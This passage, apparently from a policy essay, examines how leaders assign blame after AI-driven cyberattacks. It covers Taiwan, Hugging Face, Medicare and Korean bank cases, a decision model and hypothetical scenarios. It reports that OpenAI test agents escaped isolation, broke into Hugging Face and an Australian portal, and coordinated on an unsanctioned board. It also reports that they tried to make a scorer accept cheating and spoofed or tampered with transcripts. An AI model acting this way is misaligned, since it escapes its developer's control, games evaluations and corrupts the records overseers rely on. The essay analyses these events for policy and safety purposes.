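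Without provider records, investigators can still examine the servers, internet addresses and domain names that the attackers used, which sometimes leads them to a state. Lee describes how, in August 2026, the US Justice Department seized domains behind a scanning platform and a relay for disguising internet traffic, both built by a Chinese contractor group. The group worked for a company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. But it had been operating since May 2018, and a president could not wait eight years to respond to 26 deaths.

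Secret intelligence might be faster. An intercepted message or an informant could reveal who gave the order, which is seldom possible from servers and code. But the government might be unable to publish this evidence without losing its source, so the public would have to take the government's word. In the decision model, such evidence changes p, the leader's own estimate of the probability that the foreign party is responsible, but has little effect on r, the chance of a credible refutation, because outsiders cannot check it.

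### When one group's methods look like another's

Security analysts also compare an attacker's methods with those of known groups. Traditionally, a complex campaign suggested a state because it required skill. Anthropic states in its 2026 report that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) lists a lone political hacker, scattered criminals and a state spy among those who had recently run campaigns that would once have needed many specialists. If officials claimed after a disaster that only a state could have caused it, they would repeat an argument that failed in the anthrax case, when experts thought only a government laboratory could have prepared the spores.

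Analysts also look for more specific habits. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had AI agents imitate five state hacking groups in 20 runs on test networks. The attack succeeded in all ten runs on a simulated company network. On a better-segmented military network, the defenders stopped the attack or held it to a stalemate in all ten runs, although in one the attacker broke into a gateway after the defender's session had ended.

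In the ten successful runs, the researchers compared the agents' techniques with public profiles of the groups that the agents were imitating.

| Group imitated | Country | Share of the agents' techniques found in the group's profile |
|---|---|---|
| APT29 | Russia | 80% |
| APT28 | Russia | 71% |
| APT41 | China | 64% |
| APT44 | Russia | 60% |
| Lazarus | North Korea | 55% |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that analysts could plausibly mistake the imitations for the real groups. Somewhat at odds with this, they also argue that the agents' behaviour was too generic to tell one group from another. All the agents began the same way, whichever group they were imitating. Across the 20 runs, they used at most about a third of the documented techniques relevant to the test networks, and they did not reproduce the groups' custom malware.

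A good imitation of a country's hacking methods could give a leader false evidence against that country. If the evidence points to no particular country, a leader who wants a foreign culprit has more freedom to choose one.

Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that supplies AI tools for cybersecurity, led the study and used its own software. All the attacking agents ran on the same model, which may be one reason they behaved alike. A preliminary check with different software covered only two of the groups. The researchers compared lists of techniques but did not test whether experienced analysts who did not know the answer would name the wrong country.

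Analysts would normally weigh an attacker's technique together with other evidence, such as logs, servers, language, targets and secret intelligence. When Mandiant attributed attacks to a Chinese army unit in 2013, it relied heavily on internet addresses and the unit's location. An imitator would have to fake several kinds of evidence independently to mislead them, though faking one may be enough to start a rumour in the first few days.

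### The first day

RAND did not test what would happen if its players also had to face voters, rivals and reporters, so what follows is an inference from its scenario and from real cases.

On the first day, the president knows that vehicles, drones and robots have killed people in Los Angeles. Reporters ask who did it and who allowed these machines onto the streets with such weak protection. Blaming a foreign enemy answers the first question and makes the second seem less urgent. The opposition may make this answer even more attractive by treating any hesitation as weakness.

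Australia's 2016 online census shows how early such suspicions can arise. The system crashed within hours, and Egan and Nie recount that officials and the public speculated about a sophisticated espionage campaign by another state. Months later, investigators found that poor implementation had left the system open to an amateur attack. No foreign adversary was involved and nobody stole any data. The stakes were far lower than in RAND's scenario, since nobody died.

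The president has good reasons to speak on the first day. People need to know which machines to avoid and whether the water is safe. Officials can tell them this without naming a suspect. They should be careful with the word "attack", which suggests that somebody intended the harm. In RAND's second turn, nobody knew whether the harm was intended.

### The first week

Over the next few days, fragments of evidence come out. A security company might find comments in Chinese in some of the code, or an anonymous official might tell a journalist that the agents' methods resemble those of APT41. Either report could be accurate and still mislead the public.

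Qualifications also tend to disappear as a story spreads. Dream did not attribute the Taiwan attack to any country, but TechRadar's headline for *World first autonomous end to end AI attack against Taiwan* (2026) described it as "tied to Chinese hackers". After 26 deaths, politicians would repeat the unqualified version, and the president would have to endorse it, reject it or appear not to know. In the blame game of Edwards and colleagues, this pressure is part of the penalty for doing nothing.

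Identifying the attacker might take longer than it did in the exercise, where players learned within about a week that uncontrolled agents were responsible. Anthropic took ten days to map a campaign run on its own servers. If the agents ran on downloaded weights, investigators might still be trying to identify the model when the president had to decide on a response.

Governments sometimes avoid publicly naming a culprit. Taiwan often accuses China of cyberattacks, and its National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million a day in 2025. But when its digital ministry confirmed the July attack in August 2026, it mentioned only an "overseas source", according to *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026). *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that the ministry said it had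 determined the source but did not disclose where the attacks originated.

This is some evidence against the idea that governments always rush to blame a rival. But the ministry was responding to stolen records, not deaths, and it could say that the affected agencies had already dealt with the attack. Many Taiwanese probably suspected China anyway, so naming it might have gained the government little. The ministry may also have had intelligence that it wanted to protect.

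### The first month

By the end of the month, other people have acted on what the president said in the first few days. Congress may have passed sanctions, allies may have declared their support and the armed forces may have moved. The table gives invented examples of early statements and what would happen to each if investigators then confirmed, as in RAND's second turn, that uncontrolled agents were responsible.

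| Early statement | After investigators confirm uncontrolled agents |
|---|---|
| "We do not yet know who did this." | The president has nothing to withdraw. |
| "The attack came from abroad." | This may be true of the servers, but many people will have understood it as a charge against a government. |
| "China attacked us." | The president has to retract the charge while asking China for help. |
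| "This was an act of war." | The president also has to restrain allies, legislators and commanders who took the statement seriously. |
| "No American system was involved." | This may prove false if an American company trained the model that the agents run on. |

A president who had accused China might not admit the mistake. If the agents had passed through Chinese servers, the president could change the charge from "China attacked us" to "China let this happen". If they ran on a Chinese model, the president could say that China had built the weapon. Either claim might deserve investigation, but neither would justify the original accusation. Supporters could still feel that the president had been right about China all along. A credible refutation is less likely when the accuser can keep changing the accusation.

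Beijing would also have a domestic audience to satisfy, so it might refuse to share network data until Washington publicly withdrew the accusation. The president's rivals would call a withdrawal surrender. Meanwhile, the agents would keep spreading. A private channel could let the two governments exchange technical warnings, but a public retraction would still be politically damaging.

A statement clearing China too early would also be hard to take back. If China had launched the attack, the president would have to explain why the government had trusted China, and Beijing would have had time to prepare for the American response. The government can keep both possibilities open by saying the culprit is unknown, provided it also protects against another attack.

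Denying American involvement may be the most dangerous statement an incumbent could make. Agents that no one controls can still have a developer, a host and someone who first set them running. Tom's Hardware's account of the Taiwan attack mentions a recent example, in which an agent from the American company OpenAI breached the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. If investigators traced the Los Angeles attack to an American laboratory, the president would have to answer for letting it operate as well as for the false denial.

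## When a country's own frontier system fails

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, said the agents were its own. In September, the Australian government announced that an OpenAI agent had also broken into a website of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. Neither incident injured anyone, and both were far smaller than the disasters in the three situations. But they show whom officials, journalists and companies blamed when an American frontier system escaped its developer's control, first at home and then in an allied country.

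### Five days without a suspect

During a test of their hacking skills at OpenAI, the agents exploited flaws in the company's internal software to reach the internet. They then used login details they found online to get into Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's public service.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the attacker had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company reconstructed the timeline within hours from a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. But it did not know which model had powered the agents, or even whether that model was hosted or open-weights. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and named no suspect.

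Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported on 20 July that Hugging Face had not attributed the attack, and mentioned state hackers only in a general warning about who was building similar tools. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* relayed the company's uncertainty about the model, and Mitchell's *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production* (2026) relayed its account of how the attack began. Neither Hugging Face nor Axios pointed to a foreign state. These few early press reports can't show that nobody suspected one, but Axios would probably have mentioned a prominent accusation.

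Several things may explain the restraint. The attack had killed nobody and stopped no public service, so no politician had to tell frightened voters who was responsible. In the decision model, the political gain from accusing now (G) was close to zero. Hugging Face also had little to gain from naming a country. It depends on developers around the world, and Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads over the past year, according to company figures cited by Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. The company could give users practical advice, such as replacing their access tokens, without a theory about who the attacker was.

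The test was also short, because OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure, and two of those days were a weekend. In the anthrax case, ABC broadcast its bentonite story eleven days after an aide opened the letter to Senator Daschle. If nobody had come forward in July, somebody might have proposed a foreign culprit by the end of the month.

### How OpenAI identified its own agents

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' records and contacted the platform so that it could replace them. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials, and that this was how OpenAI learned its agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the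 public the next day.

Hugging Face knew in detail what the attackers had done but not who they were. OpenAI had the agents' records but linked them to the attack only after contacting the victim. If the agents had belonged to a company that did not investigate, or preferred to say nothing, the source of the attack might still be unknown.

OpenAI's first public account was incomplete. OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" in its statement of 21 July. A week later, it added that the second model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. In the first statement, OpenAI also described the test environment as highly isolated, but did not mention that agents had been getting around the isolation for two months.

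OpenAI disclosed the failures in a technical report on 26 August, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises them. By late May, agents had gained unauthorised internet access, and an internal team had seen some of this happening. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents taking the same kind of hacking test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of a shared software service, and it shut the service down. It resumed the tests two days later, and the agents reached Hugging Face that weekend.

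A developer with this history has an obvious reason to look for an outside intruder. OpenAI did not claim to have found one, and it went public within a day of making the connection. The admission was perhaps easier because the damage was limited and the victim, Hugging Face, was a business partner whose chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI in the announcement. OpenAI also used the announcement to invite other security teams to apply for access to its most capable models for cyber defence. A company whose agents had killed people could not expect the same goodwill, and its lawyers would probably want to examine the evidence before anyone apologised.

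### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine how the agents had behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report.

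According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They were unpaid, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

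The investigators also corrected OpenAI's 21 July statement that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, the agents developed a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept their cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Neither motive involved a foreign government, but the difference matters for preventing a repeat, because protecting the answers would not have removed the agents' reason to break in.

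OpenAI had considerable control over this inquiry. It invited the investigators, set the period under review, and reviewed the text for redactions. METR states, however, that except where noted in its report, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. Fortune gives the review period as 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research's web edition of the report lists 26 June to 13 July. Both periods begin after the first warning signs in May, so the outside report could provide little evidence of how long OpenAI had ignored the problem.

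A commenter on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted to the forum LessWrong objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for allowing an independent investigation. METR itself wants broader inquiries that would trace misbehaviour to its origins in training and test whether the developer's planned remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR thinks such an inquiry could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

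Even the limited inquiry was persuasive, partly because OpenAI was confessing, and people readily believe a company that produces evidence against itself. They would have had more reason to doubt investigators who blamed foreign saboteurs after a six-day visit.

### American and Chinese reactions

People in both countries took an interest in how Hugging Face analysed the attack. It first sent the attackers' commands to several hosted frontier models, but the providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), on its own computers.

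In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) used this to argue against judging models safe or dangerous by their country of origin. In July the Trump administration was considering restrictions on open models. Sherman pointed out that a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused to help. He also accepted that Chinese models could contain hidden backdoors. Hugging Face drew a more modest lesson, that companies should have a capable model ready on their own machines, and said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

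ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, concludes that Hugging Face mostly used GLM-5.2 to work out afterwards what had happened in the attack, although many American and Chinese headlines credited the model with defending the company. Yacine Jernite, a senior Hugging Face employee, had told CNBC that the company had used the model to contain the attack very quickly. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read the August reports closely, saw no evidence that open models had provided significant defence during the attack.

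Chinese state media used the incident to promote Chinese AI over American AI. Global Times quoted an analyst who said the incident had exposed structural flaws in America's closed approach to AI. Other experts it quoted presented China's open models as the better path, and the newspaper criticised American restrictions on them. The news agency Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model had "saved the day". On the social network Weibo, state-led accounts promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control of its model and Hugging Face seeking Chinese help. ChinaTalk cautions that Beijing did not necessarily order this, because Chinese media know that nationalism sells.

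Some Chinese coverage was much more careful. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had published their reports in Chinese as well as English. *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, drew on them for a 29 August article that treated the incident as a warning about agents in general. ChinaTalk describes the article's tone as strong but neutral and technical. In July, a co-founder of Qihoo 360, a large Chinese security company, had already asked for disclosures that clearly separate confirmed facts from speculation and from claims that still lack evidence.

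Nobody in China had been harmed, so none of this was foreign blame as defined earlier. But if a similar accident had later damaged a Chinese hospital or power station, officials in Beijing could have blamed the Americans and cited an incident that OpenAI had confirmed. The Chinese-language reports would have helped them support a true accusation, but might also have made a false one harder to sustain, because Chinese engineers could have compared the new evidence with a detailed account of how OpenAI's agents had behaved.

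### The Medicare portal

The Australian public learned of the break-in and that an OpenAI agent was responsible on the same day. The agent had entered the Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, US time, while researching public spending on medicines for an internal test. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that, according to OpenAI, the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but the company found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

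OpenAI found the breach during a review of its agents' past behaviour, which it had begun after the attack on Hugging Face. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August. The company waited 30 days before it told anyone in Australia. It then emailed a mailbox where members of the public can report security flaws to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

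Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces how the government handled the email, using almost 100 pages of messages that the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released on 23 November. The email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, and the agency's security staff first saw it the next afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact low and took the portal offline. Gallagher's staff told Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office on 19 September. He announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, while attending the United Nations General Assembly in New York.

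| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learns that its agents did it | 20 July | 11 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public hears of the break-in | 16 July | 24 September |
| The public hears that OpenAI's agents did it | 21 July | 24 September |

Hugging Face detected its own intruder, but the Australian government did not detect the Medicare breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. If the breach had stayed undiscovered, there would have been no accusation.

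The released messages show that officials were thinking about the public reaction before the announcement. On 18 September, an employee in Gallagher's office asked whether OpenAI planned to disclose the breach itself. The agency's chief information security officer said he would ask OpenAI not to make anything about the breach public without mutual agreement. The next day, somebody from the minister's office suggested briefing Australia's AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised". These are ordinary precautions, and the agency was still checking what the agent had done. But the government had time to agree on the facts and prepare its message before reporters asked who was to blame, and it would not have had that time after a visible disaster.

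### Whom Australians blamed

Albanese blamed OpenAI. He said that the agent had not accepted "no" for an answer, that the company had taken far too long to notify the government, and that emailing a public mailbox was unacceptable. A taskforce would advise on whether to refer the matter to the federal police. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the breach raised questions about whether somebody had broken the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. He also reassured Australians that the breach's impact was relatively minor.

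This was foreign blame, since OpenAI is American, but it was well founded. The suspect had confessed, so Albanese did not have to rely on disputed evidence. In the decision model, p was close to one and the expected loss from accusing OpenAI was close to zero.

Albanese did not extend the charge to the United States. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that Washington was already critical of Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and its new rules for technology firms. Arguing over a statistics website would have worsened this dispute for little gain, and nobody had suggested that an American official had ordered or known about the breach. Blaming the company gave Albanese a foreign culprit without a dispute with an ally. Even Sputnik's *Australian Prime Minister Says OpenAI Hacked Medicare* (2026), from a Russian state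 outlet with a motive to embarrass Washington, attributed the breach to OpenAI and mostly quoted Albanese.

The government also used the breach to support its decision to join more than 20 other countries in calling for control of frontier AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. Albanese cited the breach in his speech to the General Assembly as a reason for common standards. By late November, the breach had strengthened the case for the AI safety law his government wants to introduce in 2027.

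The government was also trying to attract investment from American AI companies. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September. OpenAI's security team already knew about the breach, but by Albanese's account the company did not notify the government until 10 September. The government therefore had reason to be publicly angry with OpenAI without driving it away, which may be why ministers called the breach both unacceptable and minor in the same week.

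Blaming OpenAI did not protect the government from criticism. Albanese said the investigation would examine why official systems had missed the intrusion. Jha (2026), in *What does the OpenAI Medicare hack reveal about Australia's cyber security?*, asked who was responsible for keeping those systems secure. Analysts told The Straits Times that the government had been slow to keep up with AI, and one academic complained that there was no federal oversight of AI models. The government had complained about OpenAI's delay, but its own internal messages, released at Senator Fatima Payman's request, showed that the news took nine days after OpenAI's email to reach Albanese's office.

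The messages also cast doubt on one of Marles's reassurances. Albanese had mentioned three other websites the agents might have visited, including that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and Marles said the agents' activity there appeared entirely normal. According to the later reconstruction, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to the Medicare portal. Marles may not have known this when he spoke.

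Politicians from several parties then questioned OpenAI. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reported that Sarah Hanson-Young, the Greens senator leading a Senate inquiry into AI, had asked Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to appear before it. On 6 October, a separate joint committee held a hearing in Sydney. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* lists Labor, Liberal and independent members among the committee's 12 parliamentarians. Altman declined to attend and sent Kwon.

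Kwon opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that its staff saw the breach as a technical matter, so they had contacted the agency's technicians. He said OpenAI would now notify victims at once, even with partial information, and that the week before, it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. Kwon supported a law that would require companies to report such incidents. He suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites, but he did not accuse the Australian government of negligence.

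The Australian case provides little evidence about what leaders do while the culprit is unknown, because the public never had to guess who was responsible. It does suggest that a developer's confession can keep blame on the company rather than its home government, at least between allies and when the harm is small. Chinese leaders might have been quicker to link the incident to Washington if the portal had been Chinese.

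### If people had died

Suppose the agents had instead disrupted hospitals in several American cities and patients had died. The president would have to explain why the government had let OpenAI test hacking agents with safeguards switched off and whether any regulator had known about the warning signs. These questions would raise G, because blaming a foreign culprit would postpone them.

Deaths would also make it riskier for the developer to admit responsibility. In July, OpenAI announced its responsibility within a day, but in the Medicare case, when nobody else was investigating, it spent a month checking facts. A company facing criminal charges might take at least as long, and the government would have to comment publicly in the meantime.

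But a large death toll does not by itself make a false accusation worthwhile, because the developer's records may soon expose it. The following calculation uses the earlier inequality with invented numbers. As before, the leader puts the probability of foreign responsibility at 0.3 and the loss from a refutation at 30. The chance of a credible refutation is 0.9 if the records survive and 0.2 if they do not.

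| Harm | Developer's records | G | Expected loss | Result of accusing now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Usable | 4 | 18.9 | −14.9 |
| Minor | Lost | 4 | 4.2 | −0.2 |
| Deaths | Usable | 10 | 18.9 | −8.9 |
| Deaths | Lost | 10 | 4.2 | +5.8 |

With these numbers, accusing another country is worthwhile only when people have died and the records are gone. Deaths could also raise L, since a false accusation after a disaster might bring the country close to war. If L doubled to 60, the result in the last row would fall to +1.6.

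An Australian government would face a different choice. It would struggle to dismiss deaths caused by an American AI agent as minor, and the opposition would ask why ministers had been courting the company responsible. Blaming Washington for lax oversight would deflect some of this criticism, but Australia would need American help to obtain the evidence and stop the agents.

### If there had been no usable logs

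Hugging Face had thousands of records of the attack but could not identify the model, because the information linking the agents to OpenAI was at OpenAI. Without OpenAI's records, investigators would have known in detail how the attack worked but almost nothing about who was behind it.

Agents can damage such records. According to noze, METR found that 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. ChinaTalk, also citing METR, reports that at least a fifth of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts. Investigators could work around this in July because they had many other transcripts and the message board, but a smaller group of agents might leave no independent record to check the transcripts against.

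Missing logs make blaming another country more attractive to both the government and the developer. The government can say that only a skilled state could have erased them, and the developer can say that an intruder took control of its agents. Either claim might be true, but the agents could also have falsified the logs on their own, or an employee could have deleted them. An opposition party would quickly accuse the company of a cover-up. If the public also suspected one, the government and the developer would gain less from blaming another country.

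### If a Chinese model had been in the toolchain

In July the defenders used the Chinese model, GLM-5.2. If OpenAI had used it in its test, for instance to grade answers, and investigators had found this out in the first week, an official could have said truthfully that a Chinese model had been involved in an attack on an American company. Listeners would have inferred that China was to blame.

A Chinese grading tool would change the politics more than the evidence. It would not show that anyone in China had instructed the agents, so p, the chance of foreign responsibility, should rise only slightly, though investigators would still have to check the model for a backdoor. But the chance of a credible refutation would fall sharply, because the official's statement would be literally true and the official could deny having meant anything more. The developer would also benefit, because it could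 blame the failure on a component. Chinese models make up such a large share of downloads from Hugging Face that investigators may well find one somewhere in a complicated system, whether or not it contributed to the accident.

### If a rival had already stolen the weights

Of these changes, the last could most reasonably justify suspicion. If a foreign group had stolen the prototype's weights in the spring, it could have run the same model on its own computers. Investigators who recognised the model's behaviour at Hugging Face would then have had at least two possible operators to consider.

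American and Chinese officials were already arguing publicly about theft that July. According to Global Times, Reuters reported on 22 July, a day after OpenAI's admission, that Michael Kratsios, an American technology official, had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic's Fable model to help create its own K3. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed politicising trade and technology. Copying some of a model's abilities is different from having its weights, but people could easily confuse the two after a disaster. "They stole our model" would sound like an explanation even if the stolen abilities had nothing to do with the attack.

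Good logs could settle much of the matter. In the real case, the agents had used a message board on OpenAI's own network to plan and carry out the attack, so OpenAI's copies of the model were plainly responsible, and an earlier theft would have been irrelevant. If the logs were missing as well, few Americans would believe a thief's denial, and the charge would be almost impossible to disprove. Still, theft is an awkward explanation for an incumbent because it invites questions about how the developer lost the weights, what security the government had required and why officials had not warned the public when they first learned of the theft.

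## Harm traced to a Chinese open-weights model

The developer of an open-weights model publishes the weights, so nobody has to steal them. After a disaster, investigators might learn within days that a Chinese company had trained the model, but need months to find out who had altered it and who had run it.

### How widely Americans use Chinese models

*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60 per cent of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weights models, most of them Chinese. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the three most popular models on the service in October were all Chinese. These figures do not measure American use as a whole, because they leave out companies that buy directly from a developer such as OpenAI or run downloaded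 models on their own computers.

Chinese models appeal to users in large part because American models can cost up to 30 times as much. Airbnb uses Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to answer customers. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own model on one from Moonshot AI. NDTV reports that a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

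Many people use these models in altered form. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) puts the number of Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face at more than 100,000. In a joint report on 20 November, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China warned that anyone can rename a Chinese model and build it into another product without disclosing its origin (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

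Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The chairmen argue that this lag no longer provides safety in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest open-weights model could write complete programs for exploiting software flaws. The model did this about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but NIST, the American standards agency, called the model the most capable open-weights system for cyber operations so far.

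### What Washington has proposed

In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them, including security warnings and limits on government purchases, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had earlier looked at adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would in effect have barred Americans from using their technology without a licence. Zhipu has been on that list since January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. By mid-October, the government had not listed any developer for copying American models, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

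The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a congressional bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. By November, administration officials were discussing whether to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI, hoping to discourage its use without angering industry or Beijing.

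Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the House chairmen went further, calling for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work and for their removal from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. An existing order keeps DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, out of federal civilian systems.

Both chairmen are Republicans, and Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But distrust of China is common in both parties. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backed three measures against China that lawmakers planned to attach to the annual defence bill. Those measures concern chips and chipmaking equipment, not models.

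None of these proposals would stop a criminal group from downloading a model. But after a disaster, they would be evidence that officials had known about the danger, and voters would ask why those officials had not done more.

### Attacks that have used Chinese models

The closest case to the third situation happened in South Korea, where an attacker began breaking into a series of financial companies in late September 2026. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) counted seven companies and more than 67,000 people whose information had leaked.

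The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese open-source program that directs AI models to search for ways into a network. According to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026), CrowdStrike found that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and an American model, Grok 4.6, in sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

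People could therefore describe the attack accurately in very different ways. The House chairmen called it an "early warning" and pointed to the Chinese tool and the DeepSeek model. The Business Times ran Reuters' account under the headline *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026), which mentioned the suspect's location and the American product.

CrowdStrike thought, with moderate confidence, that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. It based this on the choice of ARTEX and instructions written in Chinese. It also found a session in which the attacker had asked for help with a CV for a security researcher in Guangdong province. The attacker first entered a birth date that would have made the researcher 19, then gave the age as 26. A man who answered the phone number CrowdStrike published said he knew nothing about the matter.

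Logpresso, a Korean security company, then connected a Telegram account from the sessions to an online community created by a Chinese group that attacks websites for paying clients. According to The Straits Times' *AI-powered attacks on South Korean financial sectors linked to Chinese DDoS group*, Logpresso stressed that this did not establish who had attacked the banks. In The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security, said that traces of a Chinese tool were no reason to assume China was responsible, since anyone can download and modify such models.

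South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, told his cabinet on 6 October that people without special skills could now hack with AI, and asked officials to find out what had happened, The Business Times' *South Korea investigates possible use of AI in hacks on its banks* (2026) reported. He did not rush to blame China. A parliamentary committee summoned the heads of five banks. The attacker had got in through weaker systems used by employees, contractors and loan agents, so there was reason to blame the banks. But nobody had died, so we can't tell from this case how Lee would have responded to a deadly attack.

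Attackers do not always run open-weights models themselves. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026) reports that researchers think the attacker probably accessed DeepSeek through a proxy or reseller. If so, that business may have records, even though it did not help train the model.

In another case, a hacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai gave instructions over Telegram to an agent running on DeepSeek. The agent chose its own targets and tried to break into them, but failed every time. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports that the hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and succeeded three times. The targets included organisations in China, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*.

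An accusation against Beijing can also be right. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research company, has obtained logs showing hackers affiliated with the Chinese government using DeepSeek. But NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* also describes a group that used Claude Code inside a Taiwanese company's network. The model used was a poor guide to the attacker's nationality, whether the model was Chinese or American.

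### A hospital attack, link by link

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model that refuses most requests for help with hacking. An anonymous user removes the refusals and posts the altered model under a new name. A small American extremist group rents computers from an American cloud company and runs the altered model on them as an agent. The agent breaks into a chain of hospitals and locks staff out of patient records and laboratory systems. Ambulances have to go elsewhere, and several patients die.

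Investigators trace the traffic to the rented computers and find the weights there. The file's digital fingerprint matches that of the altered version online, and comparing the parameters shows which Chinese model it came from. Investigators can announce this in the first week. The group rented the computers with a stolen identity, so finding its members takes longer.

**The Chinese developer** could have tested the model for hacking ability before release and kept the weights private if the results were alarming. After publication, it could do little to prevent misuse. ARTEX's author stopped distributing the program publicly after the Korean attacks, but people who already had a copy could keep using it. Investigators could examine the published model to see what safeguards the developer had included, but they would need internal test results, probably held in China, to learn what the developer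 knew about the danger.

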